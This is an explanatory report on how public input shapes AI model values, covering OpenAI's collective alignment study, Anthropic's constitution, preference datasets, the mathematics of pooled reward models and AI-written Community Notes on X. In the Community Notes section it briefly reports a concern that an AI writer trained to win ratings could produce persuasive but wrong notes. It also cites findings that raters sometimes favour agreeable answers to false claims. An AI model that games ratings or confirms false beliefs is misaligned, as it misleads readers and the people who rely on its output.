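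In *Collective alignment* (2025), OpenAI compared its Model Spec, the public document that sets out how its models should behave, with the preferences of about 1,000 people. Roughly a third of them lived in the United States and the rest in 18 other countries, including Mexico, India, Kenya and Japan. They could explain their choices in their native language but had to be able to read English, which would tend to exclude people with less education in many of those countries.

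Each participant reviewed between 5 and 20 prompts, which OpenAI had selected because people might reasonably disagree about the best answer. Participants ranked four responses to each prompt and explained their ranking, without reading the Model Spec. OpenAI had generated three of the responses to cover a range of realistic opinions, and the fourth came from its GPT-4o model.

Ranking responses can reveal disagreements that voting on principles misses. Two people might both vote for a "helpful" chatbot, but one might rank the response "see a doctor" first while the other ranks it last. Participants could also write their own criteria, which gave them some chance to raise a consideration missing from all four responses. They couldn't choose the subjects, however, and OpenAI acknowledges that its choice of prompts shaped the feedback.

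OpenAI then had a reasoning model, GPT-5 Thinking, rank the same responses using the Model Spec. Its rankings agreed with participants' rankings about 80% of the time. If OpenAI measured agreement over pairs of responses, as its list of limitations suggests, random rankings would have agreed about half the time. Agreement was high on honesty, fairness and objectivity. Most disagreements were about political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

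The 80% agreement may overstate how well the Model Spec matches participants' views. OpenAI points out that the reasoning model had already learned from data about human preferences, so it might have agreed with participants even without the document. Asking the same model to rank the responses without the Model Spec would give an idea of how much the document contributed.

### Why 80% agreement can hide a minority

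The rules can conflict with most of what a minority wants even when average agreement is 80%. For example, if 900 participants agree with the reasoning model 86% of the time and the other 100 agree only 26% of the time, the average is still 80%.

A person's own average agreement with a model can be just as misleading. A resident of a remote area might agree with the reasoning model on 19 of 20 prompts but reverse its whole ranking on the medical one. Her average agreement would be 95%, even though the medical chatbot is the only one of the 20 subjects that affects her daily life. An average gives a disagreement about tone the same weight as one about access to medical help.

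OpenAI also chose to focus on widely shared preferences. A view held by 6% of participants would be unlikely to lead to a proposal, however strong their reasons. The company says disagreements among participants reveal value trade-offs and cultural divides that no single default can satisfy, and it hopes to study them in future. It has published the data, so other researchers could look for groups whose views don't show up in the average.

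### What OpenAI changed and what it refused

OpenAI tried two ways of turning the rankings into proposed changes to its Model Spec. In the automated version, a reasoning model looked for patterns in the disagreements, suggested new wording, and kept the suggestions that brought the ranker's rankings closer to those of participants. In the other version, a researcher read the responses and wrote the proposals, then used a model to check whether participants' explanations supported them. The researcher noticed subtleties that the automated version missed, including that participants would want a chatbot to respond to indirect signs of suicidal intent. But a researcher couldn't read every response from a much larger crowd.

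OpenAI then reviewed the proposals internally and classed some as changes of principle and others as clarifications. A proposal was a clarification if participants wanted something that OpenAI already intended but had worded ambiguously in the Model Spec. Clarifications can be useful, but they don't add a value that the company lacked.

One adopted change seems to have clarified the existing rule on persuasive political content. According to OwnYourAI, a technology vendor, the old text allowed such content if it was "general". The new text allows it for a broad or unspecified audience, whatever the topic or politician, and still bans exploiting the characteristics of a person or group.

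OpenAI didn't adopt two more far-reaching proposals, according to LLMBase's summary of the study. Many participants wanted the models to produce more tailored political content, but OpenAI kept its restrictions because of the risk of targeting individuals on a large scale. Participants also supported allowing erotica for consenting adults, and OpenAI deferred that decision until it had done more research and product development.

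OpenAI's caution was reasonable, because participants had judged each response on its own, without weighing risks such as harm to children or the effects of mass political persuasion. But OpenAI could have explained those risks to them and asked again, as the organisers of a deliberative poll would. It also didn't check its final proposals with participants, so nobody knows whether they would have agreed that the adopted changes matched what they meant, or accepted the reasons for rejecting others.

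The company was also less likely to accept changes to the rules with the most authority. According to OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), users and developers can override the defaults but not the hard rules. Public input therefore had the best chance of changing behaviour that users could already change themselves. Such changes still matter, because defaults also affect people who never think to change them.

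### Public input today

In the Collective Intelligence Project's short announcement, *CIP and Anthropic launch Collective Constitutional AI*, the organisers called the 2023 project a success and hoped that developers would use similar processes in building their main models. The project had little immediate effect on Anthropic's products. According to an Anthropic policy memo, the version of Claude then in use had been trained on the company's own constitution. The project later had a modest effect on a model that the public used. In its 2024 model card for Claude 3, Anthropic reported adding one principle from the project, about respect for disability rights.

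Anthropic has since replaced its list of short principles with *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), a long document that explains the company's reasoning. Its acknowledgements credit Anthropic colleagues and external reviewers but mention no public consultation. *Corporations Constituting Intelligence*, an article in the California Law Review, objects that such a thorough document appears to settle questions that should stay open to public debate.

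OpenAI gives public input a more regular role. Its staff write the Model Spec, anyone at the company can propose changes, and representatives of several departments approve the final text. OpenAI says that many changes since 2024 have come from public feedback, including forms, published criticism and attempts to gather democratic input. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* also mentions earlier pilot studies that the company ran with around 1,000 people.

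The Anthropic Public Record, the survey that found the difference in worries about jobs, is more recent. The polling company YouGov collected answers from 51,993 Americans aged 16 and over, about fifty times as many as took part in Collective Constitutional AI. It aimed for roughly 1,000 people in most states, regardless of state population, then weighted the results to match the country. Judging by its reported margin of error of 0.6 percentage points, the survey is about as precise as an equally weighted sample of 27,000. It also included people who don't use AI, many of whom would probably have failed the 2023 screening.

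But these people had much less chance to influence a model. Anthropic asked them to choose their top three hopes for AI from a list of 17 and to rate their worries about 20 possible harms. The most common hope was curing diseases, and the most common worry was job loss. These answers give little guidance on how Claude should respond to someone who is ill and far from a doctor.

Anthropic says it is using the results as a baseline to track how attitudes change. It also describes its policy proposals on safety testing and AI's economic effects as relevant to the findings, but doesn't say the survey led to them. Its report doesn't mention using the results to train Claude or revise the constitution. In a finding that bears on all these projects, only 15% of Americans trusted AI companies to make decisions about how AI is developed and used, fewer than trusted the federal government (20%) or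 independent experts (43%).

### Constitutions for publicly backed models

Some countries are developing "sovereign" models, which are national projects with public backing. Beltoft, Vistrup and colleagues (2026), in *Living constitutions*, propose that citizens help to write and revise the constitutions of such models, and use Denmark as their example. Citizens would suggest provisions, and a committee of developers and randomly selected citizens would decide on them. Each provision would have one of three labels:

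- **Settled:** the committee has agreed on the text without any serious objection.
- **Contested:** people still disagree after informed discussion. The constitution contains a main version and one or more minority versions, with a note of who proposed each and why.
- **Underdetermined:** the constitution deliberately leaves the matter open, for example because the model will operate under several countries' laws.

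A disagreement counts as contested only if it is about values rather than facts and comes from a recognisable group rather than a few individuals. In the clinic example, the main version might tell the chatbot to recommend seeing a doctor, while a minority version from remote residents would tell it to answer directly when the user can't reach one. Collective Constitutional AI rejected the two statements about liberty and the common good, which might also have qualified if the disagreement over them followed social position.

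Beltoft and colleagues leave open what a model should do with a contested provision. The model could present both positions, follow the main version unless an organisation using the model chooses the other, or hand the decision to a human. Under the second option, a rural health service could choose the remote residents' version for its own patients.

They criticize Claude's current constitution partly because Anthropic now justifies it with its own arguments instead of drawing on outside sources. The 2023 version borrowed from the UN's Universal Declaration of Human Rights, Apple's terms of service and a set of rules by DeepMind. That change seems a weak reason to call the new document less legitimate, since Anthropic also chose its sources in 2023. Their stronger point is that the new document is harder to separate into individual principles. The 2023 version was a list of short principles,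 so it was clear where one from the public could be added.

They haven't trained a model on a constitution of this kind. They tested the procedure in a simulation with 1,000 citizens and a committee of 50, half of them developers. When bad actors pushed for harmful provisions, the process held up until they made up more than about 55% of citizens. But the simulation assumed that every developer on the committee was honest. When developers held a quarter of the seats or fewer and at least three-quarters of citizens were bad actors, the constitution typically consisted almost entirely of harmful provisions. The protection therefore depends largely on trusting the developers, which many people who want a public constitution would be reluctant to do.

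Every simulated provision was also objectively harmful or harmless, and the citizens didn't belong to groups with different values. The simulation is therefore better evidence about keeping out sabotage than about representing a minority. A backlog built up even when everybody was honest, because the committee could handle only 20 items a round and new proposals alone filled all 20 places. Of the genuine disagreements that citizens raised, 18% never received contested status.

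## Does feedback from more people make a model reflect more values?

About 40 contractors compared answers to train InstructGPT. Hiring more raters from more places gives developers a better picture of what people want, but standard training then reduces the raters' judgments to one score per answer.

### How much people disagree

For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024), Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues recruited 1,500 English speakers, born in 75 countries, through Prolific. Each person filled in a survey and then had about six conversations with chatbots: two on any subject, two about their values and two about something controversial where they lived. Up to four of 21 models answered each opening message, and participants rated every answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". This produced 8,011 conversations in late 2023.

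Participants mostly agreed that it was important for a chatbot to be factual, fluent and helpful, with average ratings of 86 to 89 out of 100 for these qualities. They disagreed much more about the importance of value alignment, which had an average rating of 54, with answers spread widely on both sides.

Participants in different regions also preferred different models. Mistral 7B ranked seven places higher among participants in Africa than it did overall, while Llama 7B ranked seven places lower among those in Asia. This may be partly because people in different places ask about different things. But Kirk and colleagues found groups of people who asked nearly the same question, such as whether God exists, and still preferred different answers.

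The researchers then simulated a small panel choosing one model for everybody. Smaller panels were more likely to pick a model that suited the population badly, which is a good reason to ask more people. Who was on the panel also mattered. Compared with representative panels, panels of 100 white Americans chose models that were at least as good for the population on average, but worse for people who weren't white. The most popular model in the American sample won only 45% of the time when it was one of the four on offer, so no single model would have given most people their favourite.

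### Raters can only choose what they are shown

Raters can only choose from the answers that have been generated. In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, a Meta-led project, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) tested whether models generate the answers people want. They surveyed 15,000 people in nationally representative samples from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each person saw 20 everyday requests and chose one of four answers to each. Three answers represented the two ends and the middle of a scale of values, and the fourth was the usual answer from Llama, Meta's model.

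The researchers focused on two scales from the World Values Survey, a long-running international study. One runs from traditional and religious values to secular ones, and the other from economic and physical security to self-expression. On the first scale, for example, one grieving person might want an answer that draws on their faith, while another might prefer to hear that healing takes time.

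People in every country varied widely on both scales. When 21 models answered the same requests in English, nearly all of them scored as secular and self-expressive, and their range covered only 41% of people's scores. The models' answers therefore varied far less than people's preferences. This doesn't mean that the other 59% disliked the models' answers, because the main analysis left out every case where someone had picked Llama's usual answer.

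This limits what raters can teach a model. When the researchers drew four answers independently from one model, the set included a traditional answer only 15% of the time and a security-minded one 30% of the time, on average. Asking the model to write four answers together that "represent diverse values" raised the figures to 60% and 53%.

To test whether this improved training, they had an AI judge play a rater who always favoured one end of a scale, then trained Llama models on its choices. Models trained on ordinary answers, even answers from 21 different models, matched the judge's values better than the originals only about half the time, no better than chance. Those trained on the more varied answers did so about 70% to 90% of the time. The same judge chose the training answers and marked the results, so the experiment doesn't show that people would have been happier with the new models.

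Zhang and colleagues then used varied answers to collect the Community Alignment dataset from human raters.

| | PRISM | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|
| Raters | 1,500 | 3,603 |
| Countries | 75 (by birth) | 5 |
| Comparisons | 27,172 | 233,319 |
| Comparisons not in English | 1% | 66% |
| Median conversations per rater | 6 | 26 |
| Raters per prompt | 1 | at least 10, for 2,582 prompts |

Having ten people judge the same answers shows where they disagree. But *EVALUESTEER* (2025) points out that neither dataset lets researchers separate preferences about values from preferences about style.

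Raters' reasons can help explain their preferences, and Community Alignment includes them for 44% of comparisons. *Beyond Preferences* (Bell, Neubauer da Costa Schertel and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who writes, "I have a flurk in my glooben!" The rater preferred the longer of two replies because they thought the shorter one was dismissive in asking the user to rephrase the message in English. Without that reason, one might guess that the rater wanted more detail.

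Bell and colleagues also argue that comparisons rarely reveal values that a model already satisfies. If both answers are safe, the rater's choice doesn't show how much they care about safety. In *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs*, Petrova, Gordon and Blindow (2026) had 23,404 people in the UK and US talk to two models at once and compare them. Their results support this argument, since 10% of the overall verdicts were ties, compared with 65% of the verdicts on trust, ethics and safety. A developer who relied on ordinary comparisons could easily underestimate how much people care about these qualities.

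### How much demographics explain

Age, gender and ethnicity seem to explain only a little of the disagreement about what people want from AI, so a demographically balanced crowd may still miss much of it. Saakyan, Rastogi and Aroyo (2026), in *Quantifying the Salience of Geo-Cultural Values for Pluralistic Safety Alignment*, analysed eight datasets in which people had rated the safety of content. They estimated how strict each rater was and found that demographics accounted for about 5% of the variation between raters on average, and 2.7% in PRISM. Raters' cultural region also accounted for about 5%, most of which remained after controlling for demographics.

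These figures describe how strict people are in general, but groups can still disagree sharply about particular items. For example, all five raters from traditional, self-expressive countries objected to a comment attacking the Catholic Church, but none of the eight from secular, self-expressive countries did. In most of the datasets that allowed the comparison, about 10% of items seemed unsafe to exactly one of four broad cultural groups. The share fell to about 3% with a stricter test. Recruiting from several cultures is therefore worthwhile even though culture only weakly predicts any one person's ratings.

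Other studies disagree about how much demographics matter. Petrova and colleagues found that a model's rank within an age group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places on average, compared with 1.5 for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. One model came first among Americans aged 18 to 34 and fifth among those over 55. All three researchers work for Prolific, which has a commercial interest in demographic sampling, and many of the lower-ranked models scored too closely to rank reliably. *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (2026) found that demographic groups had similar preferences when people chose between two actions in various scenarios.

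Researchers have also tried using demographics to predict individual raters' judgements. *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation* (Orlikowski, Röttger and colleagues, 2023) found that this didn't significantly improve predictions of what people consider toxic. *Modeling Human Perspectives with Socio-Demographic Representations* (2026) reports a substantial benefit from combining several attributes.

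### What happens when 40% disagree

Suppose that 60% of raters prefer answer A, which tells a user to see a doctor, and 40% prefer answer B, which gives direct advice. A standard reward model gives each answer a single score, *r*, and assumes that:

probability that a rater prefers A = *e*^*r*(A) / (*e*^*r*(A) + *e*^*r*(B))

To predict 60%, it has to score A higher than B by ln(0.6/0.4), about 0.41, so a chatbot trained on these scores favours A.

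With 100 raters, the margin of error on the 60% is about 10 percentage points, and with 10,000 it is about 1 point. The extra raters leave almost no doubt that A is more popular, but they do nothing for the people who prefer B. Adding raters helps mainly when a small crowd would have got the majority wrong. With ten raters, for instance, A would fail to win a majority more than a third of the time.

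Whether the chatbot gives answer B at least 40% of the time depends on how hard the developer trains it. Developers usually add a penalty, with a strength *β*, for moving away from the model's original behaviour. If the model originally gave A and B equally often, the odds in favour of A after ideal training are 1.5^(1/*β*) to 1. When *β* is 1, the chatbot gives A 60% of the time. When *β* is 0.1, it gives A 98% of the time. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026), a survey of the field, also warns that this training can narrow a model's behaviour even when the reward scores would support more variety.

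### Why pooled scores behave like a Borda count

When there are three or more answers, the majority's favourite doesn't always get the highest score. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) proves that standard training on pooled comparisons ranks answers by Borda count, a voting rule that scores each answer by the average share of raters who prefer it to each of the others.

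Suppose the 60% are city residents who rank A first, then B, then C, and the 40% are remote residents who rank B first, then C, then A.

| Answer | Preferred to A | Preferred to B | Preferred to C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: always see a doctor | | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| B: see a doctor if you can reach one, otherwise get direct advice | 40% | | 100% | 70% |
| C: always get direct advice | 40% | 0% | | 20% |

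The compromise, B, wins even though 60% of raters prefer A to it. Pooling can therefore help a minority, but here the result depends on C, which is hardly anyone's first choice. If the developer's model had never generated C, A would have beaten B by 60% to 40%. The narrow range of answers that Zhang and colleagues found could thus change the winner as well as hide some preferences.

Raters can also gain by misreporting. If the city residents falsely ranked C above B, B's average would fall to 40% and A would win.

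The proof assumes unlimited data, pairs of answers drawn uniformly at random, and a reward model that can give any score to any answer. It also assumes that the reward model has no information about who made each choice. Developers have limited data and mostly compare answers their models tend to produce, so their reward models may not follow the Borda count exactly.

Comparisons also leave out how strongly people feel. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot for college applicants. Most of the applicants are well-off and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a form of aid for low-income students, so the chatbot learns not to mention it. If mentioning the grant cost 80% of users one point of satisfaction and gave the other 20% ten points, it would raise average satisfaction by 1.2 points, but 80% of the comparisons would favor leaving it out.

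They prove that no method using only such comparisons can always recover the average. A method can recover it when, for example, people's differences are equally large and random for every answer, but not when one answer matters enormously to a few people. Giving more weight to strong feelings could give control to whoever has the most extreme preferences.

### Keeping people's preferences separate

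WeBuildAI, a 2019 project led by Min Kyung Lee, avoided pooling feedback by building a separate model for each participant. It helped an American food-rescue charity decide where to send donations. Donors, volunteers, recipient organisations and staff trained models of their own priorities. These models ranked the possible recipients of each donation, and a Borda count combined the rankings. Ordinary training applies the same voting rule without anyone choosing it, but WeBuildAI's organisers could see how each model ranked the recipients and could have replaced the rule. However, every participant has to answer enough questions to train a model, and a minority can still lose every vote.

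Jury learning, which Gordon and colleagues introduced in 2022, predicts how particular raters would label a text. According to *Modeling Human Perspectives with Socio-Demographic Representations*, it bases each prediction on the text, the rater's identity and their demographic details. The developer then chooses the make-up of a jury, and the software fills it by sampling from the raters whose labels it can predict. For a medical chatbot, the developer could give half the seats to rural raters.

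This makes the weight given to each group explicit, but somebody has to choose that weight. Bachmann and colleagues argue that such decisions should be made democratically. The predictions also have to be accurate. According to *Beyond Demographics* (2025), jury learning improved on predictions from the text alone, but its developers didn't test it against a version that used only raters' identities. It is therefore unclear how much the demographic details added.

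Prompting a language model to simulate the jurors would be cheaper but probably worse. In *When Synthetic Users Fail* (2026), political views explained about 10% of the variation in real people's attitudes to gender roles, but 60% to 69% among simulated people. A simulated jury would therefore exaggerate the disagreement between groups and hide much of the disagreement within them. Saakyan and colleagues also found that language models couldn't reliably predict the safety ratings of different cultural groups, though they could help identify items that needed more varied human raters.

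Another option is to train several reward models, one for each part of the population. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* says a separate model for every user isn't feasible, because each person supplies too little data. Instead, developers can give each user *i* a personal mix of shared components:

*r*ᵢ = *w*ᵢ₁*r*₁ + *w*ᵢ₂*r*₂ + …

If one reward function measures caution and another measures friendliness, a few choices can show how much weight a user puts on each. But no mix of the two can express the view that caution should depend on the distance to a clinic. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) found that leading reward models did poorly at predicting individual preferences.

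Siththaranjan and colleagues propose having the reward model predict a range of scores for each answer, which takes fewer resources. They tested this on data in which some raters had judged helpfulness and others harmlessness. They rated each answer by the bottom of its range, so that disputed answers scored badly. On prompts designed to trick a chatbot, this reward model scored the harmful answer higher 13% of the time, compared with 25% for an ordinary one. Its accuracy at judging helpfulness fell only from 68% to 66%. However, a wide range doesn't show who disagrees or why, and rating answers by their worst scores could favour bland ones.

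### Three forms of pluralism

A single model can also express more than one set of values. *Who Should We Listen to More?* (2026) lists three ways of doing this, which Sorensen and colleagues described in 2024. A medical chatbot could use any of them:

- **Coverage:** it explains the case for waiting to see a doctor and the case for acting on direct advice.
- **Steerability:** a user or an organisation chooses the perspective, so the chatbot gives direct advice only where someone has asked for it.
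- **Population match:** it gives each kind of answer as often as people prefer it, so 60% of its answers are cautious and 40% are direct.

Population match makes sense for simulating a survey, but a remote resident who asked for help would still get the cautious answer 60% of the time. Coverage would at least show every user the minority's reasons, although someone who is ill may want a single recommendation. Steerability seems most useful to people who know what they want and can find the setting.

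Tests of steering have had mixed results. According to *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions* (2026), the OpinionQA researchers found that models' opinions differed from those of American demographic groups even when the models were told to answer as those groups. Zhang and colleagues had more success by training models on varied answers, though only an AI judge assessed the results.

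Matching a population is also difficult. *Composable Parametric Demographic Injection for Values Survey Simulation* (2026) compared predicted answers with real ones on two World Values Survey questions. Several methods put most of their predictions on a few options. The paper's own method came closer to the real spread of answers, but two questions are weak evidence.

The methods also differ in how much data and computation they need. *Prompts to Proxies* (2025) notes that models specialised for particular communities need a lot of data, while steering a model during use is fast and takes few resources. *Composable Parametric Demographic Injection for Values Survey Simulation* notes that describing a person in the prompt somewhat increases the computation needed for each answer. The answers also depend on the prompt's wording and can be stereotyped. *CommunityBench* (2026) describes designs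 that keep different perspectives in separate modules so that training doesn't merge them.

### When there has to be one default

Some decisions can't accommodate everyone. A chatbot needs a default for users who haven't changed any settings, and a charity can't send the same box of food to two places. Rules that protect other people, such as a ban on helping someone build a weapon, would be pointless if users could switch them off. When there can be only one default, a developer can reasonably want it to suit most people.

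There are also preferences that a chatbot shouldn't follow. Kirk and colleagues mention people who want human-like chatbots despite evidence of harm. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) examined whether American raters in Community Alignment favoured answers that agreed with the user. When users made invalid factual claims, raters favoured the more agreeable answer in 29% of cases and the less agreeable one in 19%, with no difference in the rest. When users made contested claims about themselves, raters favoured the less agreeable answer, by 35% to 20%. Raters don't always prefer agreement, but a chatbot that followed their preferences closely could learn to confirm some false beliefs.

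Personalisation could also make it harder for people to change their minds. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, simulated people whose assistants keep a record, *M*, of their values, *V*. At each step the assistant updates its record:

new *M* = (1 − *λ*)*M* + *λV*

If *λ* is 0.1 and someone's values suddenly change, the record reflects 10% of the change after one step and about 65% after ten, provided the new values hold steady. But in the simulation, the assistant also pulls its user back towards the old record. A strong pull can leave people with values that no longer suit their circumstances. The researchers built this pull into the model, so they haven't shown that real assistants have the same effect.

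These are good reasons to limit personalisation, but they don't justify using pooled comparisons to set the default. A single default can also treat people differently according to their circumstances. For example, the chatbot could ask every user whether they can reach a doctor, a fact that influenced the raters but was missing from the reward model's data. It would still need one default for people in the same position who disagree about risk.

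## When does a crowd set the values, and when does it only check the AI?

Volunteers on the social network X decide whether the public sees text that an AI wrote. They belong to Community Notes, a programme that X launched in January 2021 as Birdwatch. Contributors write short notes that correct a misleading post or add context, other contributors rate the notes, and X displays the successful ones beneath the post. People need at least six months of activity on X, a verified phone number and a clean record to join, according to *From Birdwatch to Community Notes* (2026). Since September 2025, AI systems have also been able to write notes, but only people can rate notes.

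People who rate AI-written notes on X are checking the AI's work, but their ratings can also reflect their values. Two raters can agree on every fact in a note and still disagree, partly because of their values, about whether the post needed one. How much such disagreements matter depends on how X turns ratings into a decision.

### How X scores a note

Raters mark a note helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful, which count as 1, 0.5 and 0. Software then searches for the set of numbers that best predicts all the ratings. Li, De and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs*, give the core formula:

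predicted rating = *μ* + *i*ᵤ + *i*ₙ + *f*ᵤ · *f*ₙ

- *μ* is the general level, or how readily raters as a whole call notes helpful.
- *i*ᵤ is the leniency of this particular rater.
- *i*ₙ is the note's quality, meaning the approval that the other terms don't explain.
- *f*ᵤ · *f*ₙ is the match between the rater's viewpoint and the note's.

The software infers raters' viewpoints only from who rates alike, much as Polis finds its opinion groups. In practice, a rater's viewpoint number corresponds closely to left or right in politics, according to *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* (Li and Bakker, 2026).

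Suppose the general level is 0.2, all raters are equally lenient, and viewpoints are −1 for the left and +1 for the right.

| | Note A | Note B |
|---|---|---|
| Quality | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Viewpoint | 0 | 0.4 |
| Rating from the left | 0.7 | 0.1 |
| Rating from the right | 0.7 | 0.9 |
| Average, if 80% of raters are on the right | 0.70 | 0.74 |

Note B has the higher average, but X would show only note A, because only quality counts. According to *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation* (2026), the core model classifies a note as helpful if its quality is 0.40 or more and as unhelpful if it is −0.08 or less. Notes in between need more ratings.

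The software also penalises large estimates, so that a few ratings don't have too much influence. A note with few ratings therefore tends to stay near zero. The penalty is five times as heavy on quality and leniency as on viewpoint, so a note gets little credit for quality when viewpoint can explain its popularity.

This is a form of bridging, and it has the same blind spot as Polis. The core model gives each rater a single viewpoint number, which captures the main political divide and little else. *Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X* (2026) explains the use of a single number as a precaution against overfitting, or mistaking noise for a pattern. Suppose a note tells readers with a certain symptom to see a doctor, and the 6% of raters who live far from a clinic all mark it unhelpful. If they are spread evenly across left and right, the viewpoint number can't capture their objection.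 Their ratings only lower the note's quality score by about 0.06, so the note would still appear if everybody else liked it. *Two Fault Lines* (2026) fitted a version with two viewpoint numbers, which could in principle detect a second divide, though the quality score still separated published notes from rejected ones.

### How many notes the public sees

*AI Writers on Community Notes*, a study by the American think tank R Street Institute, examined 423,915 notes from September 2025 to March 2026. Only about 9.6% had helpful status when the institute downloaded the data. The share that X ever showed may be somewhat higher, because notes can lose that status and some recent ones were still collecting ratings.

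Most of the rest were waiting for more ratings. *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026) reports that a note generally needs at least ten ratings before X shows it. In June 2026, 54% of waiting notes had fewer than ten, so they had effectively had no chance of being shown yet. The other 46% had enough ratings but not enough agreement. A separate filter holds back notes whose early ratings split sharply along political lines, even if most raters liked them. Someone who sees no note under a post can't tell whether raters disagreed about a proposed note or never looked at it.

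### AI writers join in

R Street counted 93 AI-written Community Notes on X in September 2025 and 8,109 in February 2026. The online publication Indicator reported that eight AI contributors wrote 50.3% of all visible notes in the first three weeks of May. *Helpful Community Notes on X, by type of author*, a public tracker, shows the AI share peaking at nearly 59% on 5 May.

X's own AI writer was the largest in June, although Indicator complained that power over the programme was passing to "a tiny group of hobbyists and researchers". Miller and colleagues, who work on Community Notes, report that their Community Writer produced 41% of proposed notes that month and 52% of those rated helpful. X therefore drafted about half of the notes that passed its own scoring rule. Human writing was already concentrated, though less so. The top 1% of human authors wrote almost a third of helpful notes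 in 2024, according to Indicator.

Whether AI notes do better than human notes depends on which posts are compared. R Street found that 18.0% of AI notes had helpful status, compared with 8.9% of human ones. But AI writers mostly choose from posts that users have already questioned, while people can write about any post. Li and Bakker ran their own AI writer for three months and compared its 1,614 notes with human notes on the same posts. X showed 13% of the AI notes and 18% of the human ones. Human notes on these posts did about twice as well as human notes in general, so much of the gap R Street found probably comes from the choice of posts.

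The human writers also had a head start. On posts with both kinds of note, 66% of the human notes came first, and human notes collected a median of 51 ratings, compared with 22 for AI notes. Li and Bakker therefore compared individual ratings as well. On a scale from 0 to 1, AI notes scored about 0.10 higher among neutral and left-leaning raters, but only about 0.01 higher among right-leaning ones. They then rescored the notes using only people who had rated every note on a post. The AI notes scored slightly higher on quality, but the difference in how many notes of each kind X would have shown could be due to chance. By the raters' standards, this AI writer seems to have been at least as good as the human writers.

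Those standards aren't the same as accuracy. Miller and colleagues cite a 2024 study in which 97% of a sample of human-written notes about COVID-19 and vaccines were entirely accurate. Li and colleagues, several of whom work for X, warn, however, that an AI trained to win ratings could learn to write notes that are persuasive but wrong. More capable models could also assemble convincing evidence for almost any claim, making errors harder for volunteers to spot.

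### What the raters decide and what X decides

The clearest sign that raters bring in values is their main complaint about AI notes, which is that the notes are not needed. In R Street's data, raters gave this reason in about half of their unhelpful ratings of AI notes, compared with 42% for human notes. In one case, an AI correctly identified the origin of a meme character but failed to recognize that the post was a joke. Raters had a view about when to leave a post alone that the AI's operators had not managed to build in.

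Contributors also supply values by changing what notes are for. X intended notes mainly for misleading posts, but Li and colleagues describe people using them to flag scams and to credit the original creators of copied material. Users also supply values through their requests, which help determine which posts AI writers see.

X decided the rest. It required agreement across the main divide, set the threshold at 0.40, gave each person one viewpoint number and wrote the conditions for joining. It publishes its code and data, so outsiders can study the programme closely, but raters can't vote on the formula. The agreement rule also gives a political minority a veto. The left-leaning 20% in the example can stop note B, but they can't get their own note shown if the other side dislikes it.

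Raters' past choices now affect notes before anyone rates them. One of the Community Writer's models learned from what people had previously found helpful, and other software discards drafts that raters would probably reject. Once rating begins, the writer can delete a note after only three or four ratings if a model predicts with high confidence that it will fail. This saves volunteers a lot of time. In June the writer produced its 52% of helpful notes using only 22% of all ratings. But the first few raters can decide a note's outcome for everyone, and a writer that learns only from past approval has little incentive to try anything unusual. Li and colleagues worry about a bland, "optimally inoffensive" style, and suggest rewarding AI writers for new approaches as well as for high scores.

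Meta's *Community Notes* says that "Meta does not decide what gets rated or written – the community does". This can be true of every note while Meta still decides what counts as agreement.

Within X's rules, though, the raters determine which notes appear. Miller and colleagues cite research that found a 46% drop in reposts after a note was attached. By contrast, people in most public consultations on AI answer a broad question with no guarantee that their answers will change anything.

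### From advice to binding decisions

The *Democracy Levels Framework* grades processes by how much control they give the public. Bachmann and colleagues describe it as running from minimal consultation to substantive collective control. The table divides that range roughly and does not use the framework's official levels.

| What happens to the result | Example |
|---|---|
| The organiser listens | OpenAI's 2023 pilot on AI risks |
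| The organiser says it will inform later work | EU citizens' panel |
| The organiser must answer each recommendation | None of these cases |
| It takes effect, but participants choose from other people's options | Proposed constitution council |
| It takes effect, and participants can add options | Community Notes, for individual notes |

In the OpenAI pilot, about 1,000 Americans submitted and ranked statements on how to make AI safe. The Collective Intelligence Project ran the exercise, and OpenAI's role was to be a "committed audience". According to the magazine Democracy Technologies, OpenAI promised in its reply to explore public input and pursue related research, but outlined no specific steps.

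The European Citizens' Panel on Democratic Resilience, which finished in November 2026, brought together about 150 randomly selected people from all 27 EU member states for three sessions over three months. The Brussels Times reports that they gave the European Commission 23 recommendations, on subjects including AI, social media, media literacy and inequality. More than 500 local events and an online platform supplied further ideas.

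The panel's members wrote their own proposals instead of judging someone else's, so they clearly gave value input. The panel still belongs near the bottom of the scale, because the Commission said the proposals would inform its work on democratic resilience, and the newspaper's report mentions no duty to adopt any of them or explain a refusal. If the Commission later publishes a reply to each of the 23 proposals, the panel would move up a row in practice, although a voluntary reply is weaker than an obligation.

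A June 2026 proposal would go much further. In *Earning a Social License for Transformative AI*, Frazier (2026) suggests a People's AI Constitution Council of 100 randomly selected Americans, who would serve for two years after three months of training. They would choose three constitutions for AI models, and a developer would have to adopt one to win federal contracts that require one. Companies could refuse and give up those contracts, but Frazier expects few would. He also expects large firms and other buyers to prefer models that meet the same standard.

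The council would select from constitutions drafted by others. Candidates would come from AI developers, research organisations and any member of the public who gathered 100,000 electronic signatures. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a government body, would test models trained on each constitution and check for undue risks. It would probably also play a central part in preparing the members' training materials, which would give it some influence over which differences they thought were important.

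A minority can take part through the signature route. A view held by 6% of American adults has well over ten million supporters, so an organised group could realistically collect 100,000 signatures. But writing a whole constitution that trains a safe and useful model would be much harder than writing a statement about distance from a clinic.

Choosing three constitutions instead of one also leaves some room for different values, depending on the voting rule. If members voted on each constitution separately, the same 51 people could choose all three. Under a rule that guarantees justified representation, any group of 34 or more members who all approved the same constitution would include at least one member who approved one of the three chosen.

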